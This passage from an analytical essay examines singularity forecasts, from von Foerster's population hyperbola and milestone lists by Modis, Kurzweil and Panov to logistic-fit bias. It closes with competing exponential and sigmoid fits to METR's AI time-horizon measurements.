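The article was partly a joke, but it had a serious argument. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, notes that von Foerster did not believe in the doomsday and expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", a thermostat for population. The article also recommended that people cooperate to halve the birth rate. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), mathematicians and demographers attacked the work in letters to *Science*, and one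 called it "ridiculous", but textbooks kept citing the equation into the 1980s. The economist Javier Birchenall, in an essay on the article described by Nautilus, found that the hyperbola did better in the 1960s and 1970s than conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth.

Writers give different dates for when population left the curve because they describe different stages of one process. The demographer Joel Cohen places the highest growth rate in history in the early 1960s, in remarks to *Popular Science* that the Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* relays. Korotayev puts the departure in the early 1970s, and SciTechDaily puts it around 1993. On the hyperbola, population grows each year by a fraction of about 1/(T* − t), which is 1.5 percent in 1960, 1.9 percent in 1973, 3.7 percent in 2000 and 10 percent by 2017. Actual growth peaked in the early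 1960s, when it was still above the curve's rate, and fell below that rate about a decade later. Total population took longer to fall below the curve because the curve had started out slightly below the true population.

In October 2026, a few weeks before the date, the world had about 8.3 billion people. Korotayev uses a simplified version of the equation, with N in millions:

N = 215,000 / (2027 − t)

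This curve passes 8.3 billion in 2001 and reaches 215 billion at the start of 2026. The birth rate has fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, as von Foerster recommended. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports that the United Nations projects the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Birchenall argues that von Foerster's forecast failed because he mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. He adds that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trends since the beginning of farming would also have been wrong, expecting today's population by the year 1000. A hyperbola can therefore fit a long stretch of history well and still fail as a forecast.

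### Do population and milestones follow one law?

Korotayev argues that the population curve and the milestone curve have the same form for a reason. Fomin had calculated that, during human history, population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next. The intervals between revolutions shrank by a similar factor, between 2.5 and 2.8. If population grows by the same factor as the intervals shrink, the number of milestones per year is proportional to population.

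The relationship can be written as N = kα^n, where n is the number of revolutions so far and k is a constant. Combining it with the population hyperbola gives

n = A − ln(T* − t) / ln α

where A is another constant. The rate at which n grows is then

dn/dt = (1 / ln α) / (T* − t)

This is a hyperbola with the same singularity date as population. The mechanism Korotayev has in mind is the feedback between population and invention.

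The explanation is plausible for the last few thousand years, and economists have built similar models. It can't explain why the same curve seems to fit the billions of years before people, when the milestones included the origin of sex and the first flowering plants. The shared date is also less impressive when compared with other attempts at the same calculation. Johansen and Sornette (2001) studied population and economic indices in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They expected a transition to a different kind of growth, which they thought might already have begun.

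Korotayev lists several other dates. In a 1909 essay, the American historian Henry Adams got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. Rein Taagepera got 2005 from estimates of world economic output, and the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 from a series of evolutionary milestones.

| Year of calculation | Data | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | Human history | 1921 or 2025 |
| 1960 | World population | 2026 |
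| 1976 | World economic output | 2005 |
| 2001 | Evolutionary milestones | 1981 |
| 2001 | World population and economic indices | 2052 ± 10 |
| 2005 | Panov's milestones, Panov's method | 2004 |
| 2018 | Panov's milestones, Korotayev's method | 2027 |
| 2018 | Modis's milestones, Korotayev's method | 2029 |

Several of these dates fall in the 2020s, but the full range spans more than a century. Korotayev himself warned in 2018 against reading too much into world population and Panov's milestones both giving 2027, saying the match involved "a very high degree of coincidence".

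### Why the date might mark a slowdown

Korotayev expects the milestones to follow the same course as population, which left its hyperbola about half a century before the singularity date and has since come to look like a logistic curve. He thinks the pace of evolution and technology has also started to slow, several decades before its own singularity date. World economic output left a similar path around 1973. He also cites work on slowing innovation and growth, including Jonathan Huebner's 2005 article on a possible decline in worldwide innovation and Robert Gordon's 2012 paper on whether American economic growth was over.

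The population evidence is solid, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Korotayev draws. If the pace of milestones is proportional to population, it should keep rising as long as population does, and the United Nations expects population to grow until the 2080s. Slower population growth would end the rapid acceleration without making the pace fall. To argue that the pace will fall before then, Korotayev needs the other evidence, about innovation and the economy, or some reason why people have become less inventive on average.

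The milestones can't settle whether progress slowed after 1973, because only one gap between them, from 1950 to 1995, extends past that year. That gap is seven years longer than it would be on the hyperbola. A slight slowdown could explain the difference, but several earlier gaps differ from the curve by a larger percentage. If progress had continued along the hyperbola after the Internet milestone in 1995, the next milestones would have come in about 2012, 2020 and 2024.

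Panov reached the same conclusion from the nature of evolution. According to LePoire, Panov argued that the pace can't become infinite because resources are limited and it takes time to find out which technologies and cultures work. Panov therefore expects a "crisis of crises" when the acceleration runs into those limits. After publishing his singularity date, he studied the slowdown of science.

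LePoire put the idea into an equation. If y is the fraction of a long development that is complete, accelerating returns alone would give y′ = ky², which leads to a hyperbola. A logistic has the form y′ = ky(1 − y). LePoire combined the two:

y′ = k[y(1 − y)]²

While y is small, the factor (1 − y) is close to 1 and growth is almost hyperbolic. Growth is fastest at y = ½ and slows from then on, so the same process produces both the run-up and the levelling off. In this equation, y reaches ½ somewhat later than the date at which the matching hyperbola would become infinite, whereas Korotayev has the slowdown begin decades before that date. Two people can therefore both call the singularity date an inflection point and still disagree about whether the inflection has happened.

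LePoire expects a slowdown because of rising energy costs, limited natural resources, the money needed to look after the environment, and fewer fundamental discoveries in physics. He counted discoveries in each subfield of physics and found that they followed logistic curves, which together form a larger one with its midpoint in the 1920s, when general relativity and quantum mechanics were new. On that curve, string physics would be half complete in 2030 and 80 percent complete in 2090. This supports the idea that a field can exhaust its discoveries. But one field may be a poor guide to overall progress, because the general acceleration LePoire describes continued for decades after physics passed its midpoint.

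Modis agrees with all three that the world is near an inflection point, but he derives the slowdown from his fit to the milestones, which puts the fastest change in 1990 and the next milestone in 2033. Korotayev's fit contains no slowdown, so he has to rely on other evidence for one, and he gives no dates for future milestones. Modis treats the infinity as a reason to reject the exponential, whereas Korotayev accepts the hyperbola as a true description of the past and concludes from the infinity that something must have ended that trend.

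LePoire also expects a milder slowdown than Modis, who predicts that the waits between milestones will keep lengthening. If the inflection came in 2000, LePoire expects change to continue at about its twentieth-century pace for a while, without speeding up further. He stresses that only half of the discoveries have been made at the midpoint of a logistic, so he expects as much development after the inflection as before it.

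Korotayev and LePoire edited a book on the subject in 2020. Their summary of it, *The Singularity in Big History*, presents the slowdown as the reasonable interpretation but leaves the question open. The book's contributors disagree about whether the pace will rise further, level off, fall or collapse, and some see no pattern at all.

### From an inflection to a forecast of AGI

Korotayev's 2020 study with Leonid Grinin and Anton Grinin, *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth*, covers only technology, starting from 40,000 BCE. Its analysis extends to the early twenty-second century, several generations past the singularity dates of 2027 and 2029.

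Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) make the sharpest change in *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*. They put the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2027–2029 "close to one" because these years coincide with the dates of the evolutionary singularity. They expect a period of 15 to 20 years in which human evolution could take several paths, and they think a "symbiosis" of people and AI would lead to a good one.

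In 2018 Korotayev had seen no reason to expect an unprecedented acceleration of technology around 2029. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since AGI could arrive while the general pace of change was slowing, or could change the pace by adding to the number of inventors. But the coincidence of dates can't support a probability close to one. When Korotayev noted in 2018 that his date matched a recent forecast by Kurzweil, the forecast was about people becoming immortal in 2029, so the same year has now been used to corroborate predictions of two different events. The milestone dates come from lists that end in the 1990s, and Panov's own method would put the singularity in 2004.

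## Is the crowding of milestones real, or produced by how the lists are made and plotted?

Modis, Kurzweil and Korotayev disagree about which curve fits the milestones, but all three assume that turning points really have come faster and faster. The lists could also crowd towards the present because people know recent history in more detail than ancient history, and because compilers decide what counts as a single event. The usual charts then make almost any crowded list appear to follow a precise law. Modis himself raised the problem that people remember recent events better, at the end of the 2012 chapter in which he argued that the Singularity cannot happen.

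### Why the line ends at the present

Kevin Drum noticed that the line on Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart stopped about thirty years before Kurzweil's book came out. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. This follows from the line's slope, because if each gap is half the time from an event to the present, an event two weeks ago must have had a successor one week ago. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, but wanted to know why the Singularity wasn't already here.

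The technology writer Kevin Kelly turned this into a general objection in 2006, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that a chart of this kind always points to the moment someone draws it, and he called the singularity "a traveling mirage". Someone drawing the chart in 1800 or in 3006 would conclude that the singularity was happening then.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". A logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show the future, so nobody can extend a line on it past the present. A forecaster can extend a straight line only when time is on a linear axis, and only after checking that the technology won't reach a limit. Kurzweil wrote that the sole point of the milestone charts was to show that change had accelerated in the past. That answers Drum, but it also means that nobody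 can use the "Countdown" charts to predict a date. The concession doesn't affect Kurzweil's own dates, because he derives them from the price of computing.

Kelly's objection is only partly right. The line ends at the present because the axis ends there, but Korotayev avoided this problem by estimating the singularity date as part of the fit. A fitted date need not be close to the time of the calculation. Von Foerster's population curve, for example, was fitted in 1960 and gave a date of 2026.

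One can also check what Modis's list would have implied in 1800. Four of its gaps had recently closed, the ones that begin with writing, Greek democracy, the invention of zero, and the Renaissance. With Korotayev's constant of 2.054, they give singularity dates of 2166, 1611, 2411 and 2110. These dates are too scattered to be useful, but they don't converge on 1800. For Kelly to be right about 1800, people then would have needed a different list, with more events from their recent past. They may well have made one, but in that case the crowding would come from how people choose events, not how they plot them.

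The charts have another weakness, which is that they plot a quantity against something that contains it. An event's age is the gap to the next event plus the next event's age. If r is the next event's age divided by this one's, then

gap = age × (1 − r)

log(gap) = log(age) + log(1 − r)

For any r between 0.1 and 0.9, the last term moves a point down by at most one power of ten, on a chart that covers about ten. The points therefore have to lie close to a diagonal line. If someone picked 28 dates at random on a logarithmic scale between the Big Bang and 1995, a straight line would typically account for about 97 percent of the variation in the logarithms of the gaps. Korotayev's 99.89 percent is better than that, but much less impressive than it would be if random dates gave a figure near zero.

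The plot can't create the crowding. If the 28 dates were evenly spaced in ordinary time, every gap would be 574 million years and the points would form a level line. So the charts can show whether the pace is steady or accelerating, but they are poor at showing whether the acceleration follows an exact law.

### Memory and missing evidence

In an "Afterthought" to the 2012 chapter, Modis played devil's advocate against his own data. An acquaintance had told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook or the Internet was. He wrote that the further back we look, the fewer events stand out in society's collective memory. He thought this alone could explain the exponential pattern of his milestones, in which case the pattern has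 nothing to do with 2045 or any other date.

Modis didn't apply this to his own forecast. If memory produced the crowding, it also produced the rising side of his bell curve, and the milestones he expects in 2033 and 2078 have no basis. Memory would also explain where he found the peak, since someone who remembers their own era best is likely to find it the most eventful. By his reckoning, the lifetime of people born in the 1940s is the only 80-year span in the history of the universe that can include as many as three milestones. He treated it as a coincidence that these people belong to the unusually large baby-boom generation.

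The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had made the argument more precisely a few years earlier. Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, first built an accelerating series of his own. He counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years and found a major development each time the number of lifetimes halved:

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Development |
|---|---|---|
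| 512 | 39,000 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,000 BCE | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | Writing, first high civilisations |
| 32 | 520 BCE | Greek democracy and science |
| 16 | 760 | Book printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Guns, Renaissance, printing in Europe |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Electricity, combustion engines, modern medicine |
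| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

Schmidhuber then gave reasons to distrust the series. He was born in 1963 and wanted to see it converge in his lifetime, which might have led him to notice patterns that suited him and ignore others. He also imagined a historian in 1525 who started with Western printing around 1444, added the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and predicted that history would converge around 1540.

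Schmidhuber suggests that milestones may seem to crowd together because people and societies give equal space in memory to ever longer stretches of the past. For example, the period from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space as the period from four to eight. He was still asking whether the speed-up was a by-product of memory when he updated the paper for the volume that contains Modis's chapter (Schmidhuber, 2012).

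This rule leads directly to Korotayev's curve. Suppose a history book gives k milestones to every doubling of age. The number of milestones back to age a is then k log₂ a plus a constant, so the number per year at that age is

k / (a ln 2)

Since a is the number of years before the book was written, this is a hyperbola whose singularity date is the year of writing. Modis's list covers about 31.5 doublings in 27 steps, slightly less than one milestone per doubling. The same hyperbola can therefore result from real acceleration or, without any acceleration, from historians allocating space in this way.

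The physical evidence could also make recent milestones look more crowded. Researchers can often distinguish events a few thousand years apart in recent prehistory. Two equally important events separated by the same interval two billion years ago would probably look like one event in the rocks, if they left any trace at all.

### What counts as one event?

The biologist PZ Myers objected to Kurzweil's use of mammals, primates and humans as steps towards the Singularity. In a passage quoted in *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), he pointed out that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions and asked whether cows were also on course for the Singularity.

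Myers's objection applies to a large part of Modis's list. Nine of the 28 milestones, from the first primates 55 million years ago to modern humans 106,000 years ago, follow the human line and its close relatives. A list centred on cows could put the first hoofed mammals, the first ruminants and the first cattle in the same period. But it would have no equivalent of the eleven milestones from rock art to the Internet, so the objection doesn't apply to the part of the series that the forecasts rely on most.

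Modis conceded that he had studied an "anthropic Universe" and largely overlooked recent change elsewhere, but argued that the human point of view is, in a way, all that counts. This focus on humans is reasonable in a history of humanity, but he also used the curve to estimate when the universe will end.

How compilers group events matters as much as which events they pick. One of Modis's milestones combines the Cambrian explosion, the first vertebrates, the first plants on land, and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, while another contains little besides the first orangutans. If he had counted the first trees and the first reptiles separately, the gaps in that part of the list would be shorter and the later acceleration less steep.

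Kurzweil's own selection has the same problem. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) asks why his chart includes the personal computer but not spaceflight, and printing but not art. *Countdown to Singularity*, a page of notes on his book's website, cites research papers as sources for the chart, such as a 1999 study of carbon particles in ancient rocks from Greenland. Such papers can establish when something happened, but not that it belongs on the list and spaceflight doesn't.

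### Twenty-eight evenly spread dates

Some simple arithmetic shows how little of Modis's slope depends on the events themselves. Take 28 dates from 15.5 billion years ago to 5 years ago, the endpoints of his list, and spread them evenly on a logarithmic scale. There are 27 steps, so each age is the same fraction of the one before:

(5 / 15,500,000,000)^(1/27) ≈ 0.445

Each gap is then also 0.445 times the one before. In Modis's exponential fit to the real milestones, the figure is 0.47.

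The match gets closer if one leaves out the last milestone, whose score Modis couldn't calculate. Spreading 27 dates evenly from 15.5 billion to 50 years ago gives a ratio of about 0.47, the same as in his fit to two decimal places. Every one of these artificial dates is within a factor of two of the real one:

| Milestone number | Evenly spread date (years before 2000) | Modis's date (years before 2000) |
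|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 billion | 15.5 billion |
| 5 | 766 million | 1 billion |
| 10 | 17.8 million | 28.5 million |
| 15 | 415,000 | 325,000 |
| 20 | 9,660 | 11,000 |
| 25 | 225 | 223 |
| 27 | 50 | 50 |

The slope thus depends almost entirely on where the list starts, where it ends and how many entries it has. With 14 entries between the original endpoints, each gap would be 0.19 times as long as the one before, and with 56 entries it would be 0.67 times as long. The finding that each gap is about half as long as the one before therefore mostly reflects the length of Modis's list. The same calculation nearly reproduces Panov's result. Twenty dates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from four billion years ago to 1991 give a ratio of 0.35, and he found 0.37.

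The singularity date of an evenly spread list is always the year from which the compiler counts the ages, however many entries the list has. Modis counted from 2000.

Modis's logarithmic buckets, which merged nearby events into a single milestone, help to explain why his dates are so evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. In his list, no milestone's age is more than 65 percent of the previous one's. If the dates had fallen at random on that scale, about 11 of the 27 gaps would have been smaller than that. Panov's list is just as regular, even though he didn't use buckets. This may be because he followed the standard divisions of the past, since most of his revolutions mark the start of a named period, such as the Mesozoic, the Neolithic or the Middle Ages. Geologists and historians drew those boundaries to mark real changes, but they also divided the periods they knew best more finely.

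The acceleration may still be real, since a world that accelerated along a hyperbola would also produce dates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. But the slope and straightness of the line are very weak evidence for hyperbolic acceleration, because someone compiling a list could get both by spacing the entries evenly on that scale.

It also doesn't explain Modis's slowdown. The last four of the 28 evenly spread dates fall in 1943, 1975, 1989 and 1995. Modis has only 1950 and 1995, so his list is sparser at the end than this spacing would make it. This may be because people need time to recognise a milestone. Modis disagrees, because the Internet's importance became clear as it spread and nuclear energy's was clear before anyone had harnessed it.

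### Are the lists independent in the right way?

In his 2006 talk, Kurzweil said people had accused him of choosing only points that fit the line. He answered that he had taken fourteen lists from people who weren't trying to prove or disprove his point, and that most of them didn't discuss acceleration.

Using lists from fourteen compilers is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't answer the argument about memory, because all the compilers lived at the end of the series. If people in the late twentieth century tend to remember the past in a particular way, all fourteen lists will reflect that tendency.

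Combining the lists may have created part of the pattern, because most of them cover only one discipline. A cosmologist lists events from billions of years ago, a palaeontologist from hundreds of millions, an anthropologist from hundreds of thousands, and a historian from thousands. If each contributes a dozen or two events, the pooled dates will be spread fairly evenly over the powers of ten, even if no single list shows any acceleration.

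Panov's list is a stronger reply, because he and Modis shared no sources. Korotayev found only one milestone with the same name and date in both lists, the origin of life four billion years ago. Since such different lists produced almost the same equation, Korotayev concluded that evolution on Earth follows "sufficiently rigorous" regularities.

But the differences between the lists also count against that conclusion. If history had twenty or thirty turning points that clearly outranked the rest, two careful compilers should have found mostly the same ones. Modis and Panov agree much better about the spacing than about the events. Important events may really have become more frequent, with each man picking a different sample of them, or both men may have had the same sense of how far apart milestones ought to be. They used independent sources, but both looked back on history from about the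 same time, and only a list made in another century would avoid that limitation.

Panov may also have known what pattern to expect. One of his sources was a 1996 work by the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza, whom Korotayev cites for the claim that population growth had been hyperbolic for millions of years. That doesn't mean Panov adjusted his list to match this pattern, and he didn't fit Korotayev's equation to the list.

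### Acceleration in things people can count

World population is the best evidence that some of the acceleration is real, because a head count doesn't require anyone to decide which events were important. Modis gives figures of about 150 million people at the time of Christ, 700 million in the middle of the seventeenth century and 1.2 billion in 1850. The world now has about 8.3 billion. The average growth rates are

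| Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| Year 1 to 1650 | 0.09% |
| 1650 to 1850 | 0.27% |
| 1850 to 2026 | 1.1% |

Population growth was therefore about twelve times as fast in the last period as in the first. In Modis's list, the gap between milestones shrank from 997 years around the time of Christ to 45 years after 1950, so milestones came about 22 times as fast. The two measures aren't equivalent, and the early population figures are rough estimates. But if memory had created all the crowding, population growth would have had no reason to speed up by even roughly the same amount.

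The price-performance of computers also rose faster in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first, and Kurzweil plots it on an ordinary time axis. But that series covers little more than a century, and Modis says population figures become unreliable before the time of Christ. These measurements therefore support a real acceleration over the last two thousand years. The case for acceleration over the billions of years before that, which make up most of the line on a logarithmic chart, depends on the lists of milestones.

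### How to tell the explanations apart

Old chronologies would provide a direct test. A researcher could fit Korotayev's hyperbola separately to lists of history's most important events drawn up in, say, 1500, 1700 and 1900. If memory produces the crowding, each list should give a singularity date close to its own time. If the acceleration is real and the compilers had no such bias, all the lists should give roughly the same date, in the twenty-first century. Dates in between would suggest a mixture. The lists wouldn't have to go back to the Big Bang, because a few thousand years already cover about ten doublings.

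Schmidhuber's imagined historian of 1525 illustrates the idea but doesn't test it, because Schmidhuber chose the three events knowing what pattern he wanted. Henry Adams's 1909 essay is a real forecast from an earlier time, and it fits both explanations of the crowding. One of Adams's methods gave 1921, only twelve years ahead, and the other gave 2025.

Another approach is to fix the criterion before counting. The stable chemical elements are an example, since nobody can merge two of them or leave one out as unimportant. Their discoveries came in regularly spaced waves and did not crowd toward the present. LePoire's count of discoveries in physics has its midpoint in the 1920s, long before he made the count. Each example covers a single field with its own limits, so they are weak evidence about the overall pace of change. For the distant past, biologists could count something like the number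 of cell types in the most complex organism alive at each date, though they would still have to allow for missing fossils.

Future lists will also provide evidence. Modis already treats the printing press, the European discovery of America and the scientific method as one milestone, although they span roughly two centuries. If milestones crowd together because people remember recent events in more detail, compilers in the year 2500 will probably combine the transistor, the Internet and AI into one milestone too.

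## Can data from a rising curve show whether it will level off?

Even if the acceleration is real, Modis and Kurzweil disagree about whether it will last, and they have only the rising part of the curve to judge from. A logistic and an exponential are close together there, and one can calculate how close. If u stands for α(t − t₀), the logistic is M/(1 + e^(−u)), and the exponential that matches its early growth is Me^u. The exponential is therefore 1 + e^u times as high as the logistic. When the logistic has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, e^u equals p/(1 − p), so

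(exponential − logistic) / logistic = p / (1 − p)

When a logistic curve is a tenth of the way to its ceiling, the exponential it initially followed is only 11 percent higher. Growth has also slowed very little by then. A logistic's percentage growth rate is α(1 − p), where α is the initial rate and p is the fraction of the ceiling reached, so a doubling time that started at 12 months is still only about 13 months.

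In practice a bend takes even longer to show, because forecasters don't know the matching exponential. They have to fit one to the same data, and the fitted curve partly adjusts to the bend. Modis found that an exponential fitted cumulative American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic did. Yet by 1951 cumulative production had reached about 20 percent of its fitted ceiling, where the formula puts the matching exponential 25 percent above the logistic.

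*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* notes that three exact measurements would determine a logistic completely, because the formula has three constants. But small errors in the measurements have a huge effect on the calculated ceiling. Suppose a quantity follows a logistic with a ceiling of 100, and three measurements at equal intervals give 1.961, 3.846 and 7.407. The table shows the ceiling one would calculate if the last measurement were slightly wrong.

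| Error in the last measurement | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 2 percent too low | 48 |
| 1 percent too low | 65 |
| None | 100 |
| 1 percent too high | 218 |
| 2 percent too high | No ceiling |

More measurements average out some of the error, but only if the process really is logistic. A more general equation for growth with a ceiling is

dX/dt = aX[1 − f(X)]

where f(X) is a braking effect that reaches 1 at the ceiling. In a logistic, f(X) is X/M, so the brake works weakly from the start. In other processes it may come on late. For example, enthusiasts usually buy a new technology first and cautious people last, so early sales may reveal nothing about how many cautious people will follow. If the cause that eventually stops the growth has no effect at first, even perfect early data can't reveal it.

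### Does a "knee" show how much growth is left?

Modis uses the deviation between the two curves to argue against Kurzweil. He expects most people to notice a bend once the deviation reaches 15 percent, at which point the ceiling is about seven times the current level.

Kurzweil had written that many technologies were approaching the "knee" of their exponential curves. Since an exponential has no knee, Modis redefines the knee as the time when a process that still looks exponential begins to affect society seriously. He gives three examples. American oil production was at 7 percent of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport. World population was at 8 percent of its ceiling when its rapid growth began. The number of transistors on a chip would have been at about 12.5 percent of its ceiling around 2012 if chipmakers could manage only three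 more doublings. Modis concludes that a process can grow at most 14-fold after its knee, which is too little to produce a Singularity.

The deviation formula supports a minimum for the ceiling but not a maximum. A series that still looks exponential has probably not passed 13 percent of its ceiling, so it can still grow at least sevenfold. But the ceiling could also be a million times the current level. For the maximum, Modis relies on a rule of thumb that a process can't have a serious impact before it reaches about 10 percent of its final size. He compares a process below that level to a tree seedling, which a rabbit can still eat. To apply the rule to a process that is still growing, one has to know its final size, and in his examples Modis had already fitted or assumed one.

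Computing contradicts the rule. Computers had clearly changed society by 2005, when Kurzweil placed Moore's law near its knee, yet the amount of computing a dollar buys grew more than 10,000-fold over the next 18 years.

Even if a sevenfold or 14-fold limit were correct, it would not show whether machines can do what people do. That depends on the machines' abilities, not on how close they are to the limit. A machine already near human level might need less than a sevenfold improvement to reach it.

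### How far off are fitted ceilings?

For *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Modis and Alain Debecker made about 35,000 fits to simulated data. Their tables give the likely error in a logistic's three constants, depending on how noisy the data are and how much of the curve they cover. For example, Modis writes in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that if the data cover about half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the fitted ceiling is accurate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That accuracy is useful, but the hard part of the forecast is over by then because growth has already reached its inflection point.

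The error is much larger for the ceiling of 1.75 trillion people that Modis got by fitting a logistic curve to two thousand years of world population data. His margin of 75 percent, at a confidence level of 90 percent, gives a range of about 0.4 to 3.1 trillion, and even the low end is far above the ceiling he got from data since 1900. The margin accounts for errors in the data, but it is valid only if a single logistic describes the whole period, and that assumption may be the largest source of error.

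Modis also writes that population had covered 23 percent of the longer curve, but the six billion people alive in 2000 were only about 0.35 percent of the fitted ceiling of 1.75 trillion. At that early stage of a logistic, the matching exponential is only 0.35 percent higher. No historical population estimate is accurate enough to show such a small difference, so the data can't support that ceiling.

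Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis says all fitting programs have this bias and noisy data make it worse. To compensate, he usually makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even so, one of his forecasts of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later.

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) measured the bias by fitting logistics to 10,000 simulated series with a known ceiling. When the data stopped at 5 percent of the ceiling, the median estimate was 0.4 times the true value, and half the estimates fell between 0.2 and 0.55 times the true value. The median fit also put the inflection point about seven years ahead when it was ten years ahead. The bias persisted until the data covered 30 to 40 percent of the curve.

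These results came from a fitting method that matched the type of noise in the data. A standard least-squares fit to the same data was far less reliable, and the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. Early data gave a good estimate of the growth rate, because that depends on how steep the curve is now. But the ceiling has little effect on the early part of the curve, so very different ceilings fit it almost equally well.

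With the better method, a process at 5 percent of its ceiling typically appears to be at about 12.5 percent. That is inside the range where Modis places the knee, so fitted ceilings could make his rule look more accurate than it is. If the logistic he fitted to the milestones has the same bias, the fastest change comes later than 1990.

Wagenvoort developed a correction that simulates new data with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short, and raises the original estimate accordingly. In his tests, the median corrected estimate was approximately correct. But at 5 percent of the curve, the middle half of the corrected estimates still ranged from 0.6 to 1.25 times the true ceiling. The correction also requires the right model of the noise and works less well when the data are very noisy.

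The shape of the curve can cause a further error. Wagenvoort and his colleagues assembled growth records for 120 technologies and found that their growth was generally not symmetrical around the inflection point. The curve that best predicted data left out of the fit was

dX/dt = aX[1 − (X/M)^β]

with β at about 2/3. A β of 1 would give the logistic. With the lower value, growth starts to slow earlier but takes longer to stop. At a tenth of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has already fallen by 22 percent, compared with 10 percent for a logistic. A forecaster who assumed a logistic would take a 22 percent fall to mean that the process had reached 22 percent of its ceiling. The forecast ceiling would be less than five times the current level, when the true one was ten times as high.

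The 120 records are good evidence of how technologies level off, but not of how likely a rising technology is to level off soon, because Wagenvoort included only technologies with data for a complete S-curve. His forecasts that draw on this history have wide ranges. For solar power in 2050, his median is roughly 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90 percent range from 13 to 470.

### Rival curves for the progress of AI

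Researchers now face the same difficulty with measures of what AI systems can do. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of software task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human professional. For each AI, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log[P / (1 − P)] = a − b log₂(T)

where P is the chance of success and T is the human time. The time horizon is the value of T at which P is one-half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give GPT-4's horizon as four minutes.

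METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), plotted the horizons of 12 leading models by release date. An exponential fitted them closely, with an R-squared of at least 0.96 and a doubling time of about seven months. A straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly. The paper also considered a logistic curve, but concluded that without any sign of levelling off, it was "essentially impossible to predict" when or whether a plateau would come.

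In February 2026 two papers used METR's data to make opposite forecasts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extended the exponential trend to 2030 and noted that at this rate AI systems would be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to 15 models released between February 2019 and November 2025. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

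Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for a slowdown. They divided an AI's capability into the strength of its base model and its ability to reason step by step, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each part follows its own sigmoid. The product of several sigmoids can look exponential for a long time, because new parts take over as old ones level off. In the fit, the base part passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning part would pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

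This is much like the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis about successive technologies. Kurzweil would expect a third part to take over when reasoning levels off. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they assume in their model that progress will plateau without another major breakthrough, so the plateau partly results from that assumption.

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their average squared error, which was 27 for the simple sigmoid, 204 for the two-part curve and 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the sigmoid because they had fitted it by minimising that same error, whereas METR had minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Without logarithms, missing by 20 minutes counts the same for a model with a four-minute horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon, so the latest models largely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison isn't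 fair and that they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to prove that progress is ending.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, shows that the next model released was already well above the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR's January 2026 figures give GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection, a horizon of about three and a half hours, so the ceiling would be no more than about seven hours. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos's horizon at 16 hours or more.

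That result doesn't refute the two-part curve, which was supposed to keep pace with the exponential until July. METR's series may not be able to test it either, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The main alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. The index has no natural unit like minutes, but it isn't limited to one set of tasks. According to Epoch, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is slightly faster than the average of 14 points a year since September 2024, so no slowdown was visible by then. But the two months from July to September are too short to rule out a bend in July.

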